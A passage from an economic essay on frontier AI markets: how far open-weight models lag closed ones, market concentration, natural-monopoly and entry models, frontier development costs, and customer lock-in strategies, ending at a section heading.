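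How much the copying helped is disputed. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributes part of China's rapid progress to it. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. The amount of copied data suggests that distillation can't have replaced ordinary training. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the roughly 15 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Those tokens could still help considerably, because worked examples of hard tasks are most useful late in training. Distillation gives a company the stronger model's responses to the questions the company asked, but not the model's parameters, and it provides little help in surpassing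 that model.

Even a rival that copies nobody benefits as training gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with about a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for the original GPT-4, yet V3.2 scores 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The leaders benefit from the same savings, so a rival can reach last year's level cheaply but still has to spend heavily to match this year's. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that exploring new methods is expensive, and followers can avoid much of that expense.

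Competitors can run an open-weight model, retrain it for a special purpose or build a product on it the day it is released. They usually don't get the training data or the full training method, and they have to wait for someone else to release the next version. The licence may also limit what they can do. Amazon, for example, wants a share of the revenue that other companies make with Ergo.

### The gap among the top companies

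The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 runs from 155.4 to 165.8, so the index can't reliably rank the top three.

The lead also changes quickly. GPT-5.2 narrowly passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, less than a month after Gemini's release. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's models the following February, and a larger version of GPT-5.4 passed it two weeks later. Judging by their public models, these companies were weeks or at most a few months apart. Epoch AI warns that leading developers do not always release their most capable models, so one company could be further ahead than its products indicate.

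### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI's latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that open model. They then averaged the delays. The average capability gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months and 7 points.

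The phrase "not significantly better" makes the test lenient. The researchers recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from the previous August but below Gemini 3 Pro from November. Under the strict rule, it had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old, although the uncertainty in both scores was larger than the gap between them.

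Other methods give shorter lags. In June, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* compared each open model that set a new record for open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, with the earliest closed model with the same score. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 but only 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This method measures the gap on the day of a strong open release, when it is narrowest. Epoch AI's average also includes the weeks before the next such release, when closed models increase their lead again.

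Extending such trends has not worked well. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a straight line to the falling lags on the Artificial Analysis index and concluded that the gap would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On 2 December, Lambert estimated that Chinese open models were four to six months behind. American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind, and Ergo had cut that to six. Earlier in the year, Lambert had observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that every four to six months a new open model prompts talk that the gap is the smallest ever.

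The lag also depends on the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking, and The Decoder summarised the results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI tested hacking and the ability to follow furniture assembly in photographs. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones.

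| What researchers tested | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks and simulated networks | AISI, summer 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Hacking benchmarks | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

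### Why benchmarks can understate the gap

The difference between the last two rows is probably the best evidence that public scores overstate how good open models are. Developers can practise on public questions or similar ones, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively. Benchmarks that a company selects for its own launch are even weaker evidence. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, which would suggest that it hardly lags behind OpenAI.

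A comment on *How far behind are open models* cites a November 2025 test of long tasks by the evaluation group METR. A Kimi K2 model completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 58 minutes, matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released almost nine months earlier.

Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models are more robust than open ones with similar benchmark scores. Robustness matters most to an office worker who keeps bringing the model new kinds of problems. Developers of closed models also see how people use their coding tools and can train on tasks from real jobs, which a company that only publishes weights can't do.

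For routine work such as sorting invoices, however, the benchmark gap between closed and open models can overstate the practical difference, because a better closed model adds little once an open one is good enough.

### Market shares

If rivals catch up quickly, customers should be spread across many suppliers. Economists measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

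HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

For three companies with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 10,000 × (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 in this example. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

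Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of 1,149 for the use of models in July 2026, equivalent to about nine equal suppliers. The largest supplier had 19% of the market. Measured by how many frontier models each developer released in 2025, the index was only about 490. Measured by country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all these models come from the United States and China. The 2026 country figure is based on only 23 models, but the index was already high in 2025, when China released 79 of 164 frontier models and the United States released 68, which together contribute about 4,000 to the index.

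The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account. Akimitsu cautions that it is a snapshot of one platform. It excludes ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, direct purchases from model developers, and open models that companies run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service built for switching, so they are probably quicker than most to try a cheaper model. China AI Dispatch's *The silicon curtain* reports that Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter rose from 11.5% to 45% in about six months of 2026, which is faster than most large businesses could change suppliers.

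OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, but profits depend on how much customers spend. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of its tokens in July, and American developers' models handled about 33%. If the American models cost five times as much per token, they would account for about 71% of spending.

Customers spread their tokens over many developers, as Akimitsu found, but most of their spending goes to a few. Anthropic's 55% share of what businesses spend on language models through APIs adds 3,025 to the index on its own, well above the threshold for high concentration.

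### Lambert's split market

Lambert expects this division to last. In a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts a split market like the one Gertz and Kilcrease describe, with demanding users paying large premiums for closed models and most other uses moving to open ones. He bases this mainly on coding agents, which already make their users visibly more productive. He would pay $2,000 a month for them, and expects their users always to prefer the best model to an adequate one.

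Closed developers can also design the model, the software around it and the hardware to work together. The essay therefore predicts a small oligopoly like today's cloud market, with OpenAI and Anthropic each worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

With open models, a business would pick one that does a particular job well enough, adapt it and keep using it. Many companies would compete at each step, from adapting the model to running it, so prices would fall close to cost. Lambert thinks that this market will be worth more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but that no single company will capture much of that value.

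The prediction fits current spending patterns, but the cheap half has not yet become a commodity business. The investor Tunguz (2026) found in July that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest cost about 90% less. In November Lambert blamed the shortage of chips, which weakens price competition even among the companies that run open models.

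The expensive half could shrink, too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. If so, closed developers would have to keep finding harder work that open models can't do. Anthropic's revenue still grew about 47% in the quarter when these models were spreading, which suggests most of its customers had not yet left.

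### What could slow imitation

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and they are short of advanced chips. American law restricted the sale of these chips to China, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that Chinese companies could legally rent them remotely, even from data centres inside the United States. In November BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule to stop this.

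According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule has required a licence since 19 November to supply advanced chips for a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

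The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed, which is roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. At typical efficiency, that many chips would need about seven months to repeat the final training run of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the run's size. Chinese developers could still rent enough chips for experiments and small models, but not enough to train a leading model quickly. The rule can't have affected the lags measured in December, because developers trained those models before it took effect.

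The long-term effect of export controls depends partly on politics, which has not moved them steadily in one direction. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how Washington reopened a route for selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China in January. A shortage of computing power would make distillation more attractive. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as one of several ways Chinese developers make up for the chips they lack, along with smuggling and remote access.

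OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called distillation a technical problem in July (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). Closed developers can make it harder by checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious patterns of use, but stricter checks also inconvenience honest customers. Toner (2026) described this trade-off to the US Senate when discussing how companies prevent misuse in general.

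Withholding the best model works better because nobody can distil a model they can't query. The June essay in Interconnects predicts that developers will release their strongest models in their own products before offering them through APIs, partly for this reason. A long delay would be expensive for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue by selling tokens.

China could also cut off the supply of open models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that since June officials had been discussing whether to limit foreign access to the country's most advanced models, but had made no decision by July. Foreign companies could keep using the versions they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind.

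### Whether open models will keep up

Those who expect open models to keep up can point out that these models have stayed within about ten months of the frontier on nearly every measure since late 2024, although closed developers have far more computing power. Interconnects said in April that it was surprising closed models had not pulled further ahead. Distillation helps explain this, but Lambert gives more weight to skilled researchers with just enough computing power, and doubts that a crackdown on distillation would decide the outcome.

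Lambert nevertheless expects the American closed developers to pull clearly ahead, mainly because of money. Each generation of models costs more to train, and a company that gives its model away has less revenue to pay for the next one. In April he predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would struggle to raise funds, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. On that schedule, steady lags in December are not yet evidence against his prediction.

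Some large companies have other reasons to pay for open models. Amazon can sell the computing that runs Ergo, and NVIDIA does not want to depend on a few huge customers that might design their own chips. But these companies could stop paying. After NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Lambert expected the company's generous funding for open models to end. Within weeks, however, NVIDIA announced another open model, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027.

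## Why the cost of frontier development may leave only a few companies

NVIDIA can treat an open model as a cost of selling chips. But a company that makes its money by selling access to its models has to recover what it spent on them from customers, which is easier with many customers than with few. A large developer therefore has an advantage over a small one even if their researchers are equally good. That advantage could leave only one or a few companies at the frontier.

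### The test for natural monopoly

A producer has economies of scale when its average cost falls as it sells more. For an AI developer,

average cost = c + F / Q

where c and F are the marginal and yearly fixed costs, as before, and Q is sales in millions of tokens. Take the earlier example, with c at $2, F at $10 billion and sales of 5,000 trillion tokens a year. One company serving the whole market would have an average cost of $4. Two companies splitting it evenly would each have an average cost of $6, and four would each have one of $10.

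Economies of scope arise when one company can supply several products more cheaply than separate companies could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, give the example of one language model that can both plan holidays and find errors in computer code. If general training cost $10 billion and adapting the model to each use cost another $0.5 billion, one company could serve both uses for $11 billion, while two specialists would spend $21 billion in total.

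A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, for any way of dividing the total output Q into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a given amount. If every company has the same F and c, one company spends F + cQ and two spend 2F + cQ, so the single company is always cheaper by F. Vipra and Korinek accordingly noted that a single producer would be the most efficient arrangement, since companies that train large models for the same tasks duplicate each other's costs. They added that it would also give that producer a great deal of market power.

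Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training is expensive and answering a question is cheap, but they don't think this makes AI a natural monopoly. They compare a developer to a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory is at capacity, a second company may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first could. The comparison doesn't suit AI very well, because a developer that runs out of capacity can rent more chips and copy its model onto them without training it again, whereas a new rival has to pay for training.

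Goldstein and Salib have a stronger argument when they say that models differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one model for code and another for mathematics, so no single model is best for everyone. A second company's research also does more than duplicate the first's, because experts disagree about which methods will work. Goldstein and Salib argue that the only way to find out is for many companies to make large bets. The natural monopoly test takes the product as given, but frontier developers are still working out what to build.

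Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed costs are small compared with the market. They compare speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train with perhaps $5 billion a year for inference and expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. The training figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and work on the next model. The size of F also doesn't change the result of the test, because one company is cheaper than two whenever F is above zero. But it does affect how many companies can survive despite duplicating these costs, which matters more for the balance of power.

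User data could also favour whichever company has the most customers. Their essay treats it as much less important now that developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. This seems right, but size is still an advantage, because building good problems and practice environments costs the same however many customers a developer has. That cost adds to F.

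### How Korinek and Vipra changed their account

When Vipra and Korinek published the first version of their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. They described a "tendency towards natural monopoly" among the most capable models and intense competition among less capable ones. They suggested that governments might have to regulate the leading developers much like public utilities.

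In April 2024 Korinek and Vipra presented a new draft of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* to a panel of economists, in which they now wrote of a "tendency towards concentration". By November 2024, when they published *Concentrating Intelligence*, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. OpenAI still led, but its best model would have beaten the fourth-ranked developer's in only about 58% of comparisons. OpenAI had also cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra thought that leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs, which is close to what Bertrand predicted.

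The change is smaller than it looks, because the 16 developers had passed a model that was 20 months old, and the 2023 paper had already predicted plenty of competition behind the frontier. The surprise was that Google, xAI and Anthropic had almost caught up with OpenAI, though the first version had allowed for "a single, or a small number of" leading producers.

Korinek and Vipra also kept their argument that frontier models were becoming more expensive so quickly that a market of any given size could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market was growing too, and they did not know whether the required investment or expected profits would rise faster.

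The market has stayed concentrated in the two years since, with a different leader but about the same number of leading companies. At the end of 2023, products from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft took 69% of spending on generative AI models. Anthropic was then too small to be listed separately, but by the third quarter of 2026 it had more revenue than OpenAI. Google and Meta had models close to those of OpenAI and Anthropic in May.

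In 2024, Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of RAND, an American research organisation, examined the same question in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a paper now mainly of historical interest. They drew up general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to the way developers build models and applied them to the market for pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Goldstein and Salib object that this study and others like it came before DeepSeek's cheap models and before reinforcement learning became the main way to improve a model.

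### How many companies a market can support

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the Irish economist John Sutton studied why some industries keep only a few companies however large the market becomes. He started from a simple model of free entry, in which the number of companies depends on the size of the market and on fixed costs.

Suppose customers spend a total of S dollars a year on AI models whatever the price, and n identical companies compete to serve them. Each company chooses how much to produce, and the price settles at the level that sells everything. Economists call this Cournot competition. It suits an industry in which companies contract for computing capacity long in advance and then have to sell what that capacity can produce.

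A company that sells one more unit receives the price p for it, but the extra supply slightly lowers the price of everything else the company sells. With n equal companies, this loss comes to p/n. Each company therefore expands until

p − p/n = c

which means that a fraction 1/n of the price is left after paying the marginal cost. Each company has revenue of S/n and keeps 1/n of it, so it earns S/n² before paying its fixed cost F. New companies enter as long as they can cover F, and entry stops when S/n² = F, or

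n = √(S/F)

If S is $400 billion a year, about twice the revenue Anthropic forecasts for itself in 2028, and F is $25 billion, then S/F is 16 and four companies survive.

| Number of companies | Margin over marginal cost | Each company's earnings before fixed cost | Result after paying $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $100 billion | $75 billion profit |
| 3 | 33% | $44 billion | $19 billion profit |
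| 4 | 25% | $25 billion | break even |
| 5 | 20% | $16 billion | $9 billion loss |

The number of companies grows with the square root of spending, so spending would have to quadruple to $1.6 trillion for the market to support eight companies instead of four. If F also quadrupled, to $100 billion, the market would still support only four.

Sutton's main contribution was to explain why F might rise in step with S. In some industries companies choose how much to spend on improving their product, and customers go to whoever has the best one. A larger market makes each improvement more valuable, so companies spend more on improvements, and the extra spending uses up the room that growth would have made for new entrants. Suppose each developer must spend a share r of its revenue on research and training to keep up. F is then r × S/n, and the entry condition becomes

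n = 1/r

In this calculation, the size of the market doesn't affect how many companies survive. If keeping up costs each company a quarter of the market's total revenue, four survive whether customers spend $100 billion or $10 trillion, and if it costs half, only two do.

The recent history of AI roughly fits this pattern. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that generative AI was a $3 billion market in 2023. At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI alone now take in about $108 billion a year, 36 times as much. Korinek and Vipra also cite a finding that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about 3.1-fold a year, a rate that would increase it about 30-fold over three years. If both figures are right, S/F rose by only about a fifth, and a market with room for four companies in 2023 would still have room for four. But if training costs had only doubled each year, they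 would have risen eightfold, and the number of viable companies would have doubled.

### How price competition can end in monopoly

Competition is fairly gentle in the Cournot model, since even with four companies, each keeps a quarter of the price as margin. It is harsher in the Bertrand model, where a company can cover F if it is alone but not if it has a competitor.

A company that foresees this will not enter a market that already has one supplier. If several have already entered, they lose money until all but one leave. In the example above, four developers that sold tokens at cost would each lose $25 billion a year. Once three had left, the remaining developer could raise its prices.

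Fierce price competition can therefore lead to concentration, although people in the debate often treat the two as opposites. Today's cheap tokens could be a stage on the way to a single supplier. Korinek and Vipra describe the same sequence among digital platforms in the 2000s. Many companies entered and lost money for years, each hoping to be the survivor. When the losses became unsustainable, one or a few remained and began to earn monopoly profits.

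If only one frontier developer remained, older and open-weight models would limit its prices more than the threat of new competition would. Customers would pay only for the improvement over those models. A new competitor would have to pay for training first, and could then face a price cut that kept it from recovering the money. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen at that rate, they suggest, a competitor could have built a parallel line two years later for an eighth of the price. A frontier monopoly would therefore cover roughly the latest year of progress, and its value would depend on how much AI improves in a year.

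The entry model also casts doubt on a scenario in Goldstein and Salib's essay. They imagine that by 2045 four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of the world economy, and that competition has cut their profits to 1% of revenue. Prices would cover little more than the computing and energy needed to run the models, leaving each company about $100 billion a year for research and training. If only 25% of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill went to developing models, that alone came to about 15% of its revenue. Four companies could survive on a 1% margin only if frontier development became very cheap relative to sales, which would probably mean that progress had slowed. Otherwise some companies would have to leave the market, or prices would have to rise.

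### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Estimates of training costs have risen quickly, but they don't measure the full cost of developing a frontier model. Korinek and Vipra put the cost of the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million, and warn that such figures usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. The same caution applies to DeepSeek's report that it trained V3 for just over $5 million.

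Korinek and Vipra thought simple extrapolation could put the cost of a model at a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If training costs grew 3.1-fold a year from Gemini Ultra's, a training run would cost about $350 billion in 2030 and more than $1 trillion in 2031. The 2030 figure is well above Anthropic's forecast of its total 2028 revenue. Korinek and Vipra say that no part of the economy can outgrow the whole forever, so the rise in costs has to slow at some point. Until then, companies that can't raise the money will drop out with each increase.

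Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill of nearly $10 billion gives a rough value of F for 2026. If half of that went to research and training, F would be about $20 billion a year before salaries. Anthropic and OpenAI take in $108 billion. If all other developers together take in half as much, S is about $160 billion. The formula then gives √8, or just under three companies. If only a quarter of the computing bill went to development, F would be $10 billion and the market could support four companies.

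At least four companies are trying to stay at the frontier, which is probably close to or above the number the market can support. OpenAI's losses are consistent with this, since companies may spend more than the current market can support because they expect it to grow. But the formula probably somewhat underestimates how many companies can survive. It predicts a margin of 25% over marginal cost for four equal companies, while estimates of gross margins in 2026 range from 40% to more than 70%. Models are not identical and computing is scarce, so developers keep more of each sale than the Cournot model predicts, and that extra income can support another company or two.

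Anthropic's history suggests that reaching the frontier used to be fairly cheap. Mowshowitz calculated from its October prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money in five years because customers had paid for most of the rest. A newcomer today would have to match rivals that already have large revenues, while spreading its fixed cost over far fewer customers.

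Staying at the frontier will be much more expensive. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more. That is almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate and six times the money it had in October. The figure overstates the cost of entry, because much of this computing will serve customers, and a smaller rival would need less of it. But Anthropic must pay for most of it regardless of sales, so inference becomes less of a marginal cost and more of a fixed one. The contracts also make it harder for Anthropic to withdraw if prices collapse, so a price war between companies with such contracts could last a long time.

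### Companies that merged or gave up

Some consolidation has already happened within Google, which combined its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Vipra and Korinek say the main purpose was to avoid duplicating work. The argument for natural monopoly applies the same reasoning to a whole industry.

Three start-ups gave up much of their independence in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for all three deals was the realisation that rising costs left room for fewer developers. Futurum Group, a technology research firm, reports that Inflection then turned to its chatbot Pi and to software that automates office work. Character.ai concentrated on chatbots, and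 the German company Aleph Alpha moved to AI tools for governments and companies that want control over their own systems.

None of these companies had ever led the field, and start-ups fail in every young industry, so their departure is only modest evidence about the frontier. xAI is a more informative case. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three best models. Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. In February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX, which put a very expensive developer inside a company that also sells rockets and satellites. The merger doesn't prove that xAI would have failed alone, since Musk controlled both companies.

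More companies can now train a good model, and Thinking Machines and Amazon both released notable open models in 2026. But the number that can afford to compete to build the best one has stayed at around four.

### Entrants that can afford to lose money

The entry model assumes that companies leave when they can't cover their costs, but some can cover losses on AI with income from their other businesses. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving its Llama models away, and Korinek and Vipra think free models may even have helped the people who make content for its social networks. Google's annual revenue passed $400 billion in 2025. A loss of $9 billion a year on AI models, which is what each company loses in the five-company example, would be only about 2% of that.

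A rich owner doesn't necessarily increase the number of companies. Suppose four developers are breaking even and a fifth enters whose owner will cover its losses. Each of the five now earns $16 billion a year before a fixed cost of $25 billion, so each loses $9 billion a year. The fifth can continue indefinitely, but one of the other four eventually has to leave, which returns the market to four companies. Five can survive only if every one of them has an owner willing to cover that loss. The subsidy mainly affects which companies survive, and those that depend on selling models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are most at risk.

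Governments might also pay for frontier development, since a country that fears depending on foreign models may want its own developer even if that developer never makes a profit. They already spend on this scale for chips, and Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion from the United States, €43 billion from the European Union and a Chinese fund of $47.5 billion. Each would cover about two years of the $25 billion fixed cost in the example.

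Goldstein and Salib doubt that state-funded developers would do well, because private investors are already investing heavily in AI and companies are competing for a small number of skilled researchers. Money alone has also not been enough in the past. In 2017 Google had the most computing power and had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. A state would probably find it much easier to support a developer that stays a year behind the leaders, which would still limit what the leaders could charge.

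Subsidies can also make a market more concentrated. Vipra and Korinek warn of predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost to drive out or deter rivals, then raises prices. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it charged nothing, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said each conversation probably cost a few cents. Predatory intent is hard to prove because a company trying to attract its first customers behaves in much the same way.

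Investors can also keep rivals in business, which OpenAI has tried to prevent. Korinek and Vipra report that in October 2024 it insisted that investors in its new funding round, including NVIDIA, agree not to back its competitors. This did not work for long, since NVIDIA was among the buyers of Anthropic's shares in November 2026. A chipmaker gains when several developers bid for its products, so it has a reason to help fund more of them than the market would otherwise support.

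## How AI companies try to keep customers and profits

High fixed costs limit the number of developers, but those that remain still lose sales if customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. Narayanan and Kapur expect token prices to fall to marginal cost, but think developers can avoid this by moving "up the stack", from selling access to their models to selling products built on them. Their example is business software, whose gross margins have stayed at 75% or more for decades, partly because changing suppliers is so painful for customers.

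### From buying tokens to relying on an AI worker

An insurance company might send claim letters to a model through an API and get summaries back, paying by the token. Its programmers can send the same letters to another company's model by changing a setting in their routing software, though they would want to test the new model on some old letters first, which might take a few days. Customers at this stage do switch. MIT Sloan's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* (2026) describes a study in which closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Akimitsu's figures showed Chinese open-weight models well ahead there by July 2026, although OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most.

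The insurer then buys its staff a finished product, such as ChatGPT. Changing supplier now requires another security review and some staff retraining. Employees have also saved instructions that work well with one model but may work badly with another.

Once an insurer connects an AI product to its own records, as OpenAI's company knowledge feature allows, switching suppliers becomes more expensive. The insurer has to decide which files each employee may see and check that the system enforces those limits. It still owns the files, but it would have to repeat this work with a new supplier.

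Next, the insurer lets AI agents carry out whole procedures, such as checking a policy, requesting a repair estimate and approving a small payment. It has tested the agents on hundreds of past claims and written rules for the exceptions. If it switched to a different model, it would have to run all those tests again, because the new model might make different mistakes.

Finally, the insurer takes on an AI worker. Anthropic launched one in June. As described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), Claude joins a company's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, remembers relevant information from them and accepts tasks from anyone there. Anthropic says this gives it "tacit knowledge" of the work, and that an internal version creates 65% of the code of Anthropic's own product team. At the insurer, Claude might learn that one garage inflates its estimates, or that the finance team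 always needs figures two days before the official deadline. Because nobody has written these things down, the insurer cannot hand them to a new supplier. Narayanan and Kapur warn that such a worker, present in every team, becomes an employee that "effectively cannot be fired".

That claim seems too strong for the current product. Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* says that administrators can view, edit and delete Claude's memory, so the insurer could copy the contents for use with a rival's AI. The messages also stay in Slack after a customer disconnects Claude. A new AI worker could read years of them in a few hours, which no new employee could do. The insurer would still lose whatever Claude had worked out but not recorded, and would probably face some weeks of avoidable errors.

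The cost of switching determines how much extra an AI supplier can charge. If switching would cost an insurer $3 million and it plans three years ahead, its current supplier can charge up to $1 million a year more than an equally good rival. But a supplier that expects to earn an extra $3 million from a customer after signing it up can afford to offer nearly that much in upfront discounts. Anthropic, for example, gave eligible companies an introductory credit for Claude Tag. If several suppliers compete this way, customers receive much of the profit from lock-in as discounts. Lock-in is therefore most profitable for a supplier that signs up customers while it has the best model and doesn't need to offer discounts.

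### How well the five sources of lock-in have worked

Narayanan and Kapur identify five ways for developers to hold on to customers and charge them more: embedding, ecosystems, commercial terms, behaviour and pricing.

AI developers are investing heavily in embedding, which is what happened to the insurer. OpenAI has set up a subsidiary with $4 billion to place its engineers inside customers' businesses and build AI systems around their work. The main obstacle is that a company's most important records are usually in software from Salesforce, Workday or SAP, where AI developers have little access. Other companies want the same position. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* (2026) lists Microsoft's Work IQ, the start-up Viktor, and Glean, a $7 billion company whose software sits between AI models and a business's data. Claude Tag started on Slack, which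 Salesforce owns. Salesforce made Claude the default model there in August, but a supplier whose AI worker runs in another company's software depends partly on that company's decisions. Embedding is the most promising of the five approaches, though AI workers are too new for anyone to know how hard they are to replace.

Ecosystems have been the least successful way to keep customers. Windows became more valuable as more programmers wrote software for it, and OpenAI hoped for something similar when it opened the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots. Narayanan and Kapur consider the store unsuccessful and Claude's collection of plug-ins too limited to keep anyone from leaving. Training on customers' data could have a stronger effect, since each new customer would improve the model and so attract others. Most businesses have refused to allow this, but data from one willing insurer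 might be enough to improve a model for every insurer, so the others' refusal may not protect them.

AI companies try to keep customers with multi-year contracts, prepaid credits and discounts for promising to spend a certain amount. Experienced buyers recognise these terms and, before signing, ask for the right to take their data elsewhere. Bundling is harder to resist. Microsoft includes Copilot in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in its Workspace office software, so the AI seems to cost nothing extra. OpenAI and Anthropic have no office software of comparable reach, but bundling has not kept them out of the market. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April, even though many of those customers already had a competing assistant.

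Behavioural lock-in comes from the people who use the product. Employees get used to one supplier's tools and may lose the ability to do the work unaided. Users can also become attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back. The protest showed that attachment can be strong, at least among consumers, but these users were attached to one model, and developers replace their models every few months. A supplier's reputation may keep customers for longer. Narayanan and Kapur compare some AI work to legal advice, whose quality clients find hard to judge even afterwards. Such clients tend to stay with a name they trust, even when a competitor charges less.

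AI companies can earn more from customers who are already locked in by charging for the value of the work instead of the computing it uses. Suppose handling a complaint costs a company $5 in staff time and an AI agent can do it with 10 cents of computing. A developer that sells tokens at twice their cost makes 10 cents, while one that charges a fifth of the staff cost makes 90 cents. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has similarly said that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence". Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, already charges 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolves. But Intercom built that agent on other companies' models, so the extra profit goes to Intercom rather than the model developers. Developers mostly can't yet measure results inside their customers' businesses. Payment by result is also easy to cheat, since a customer can put three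 complaints into one ticket and a supplier can close a ticket without solving the problem.

### Whether customers stay by choice

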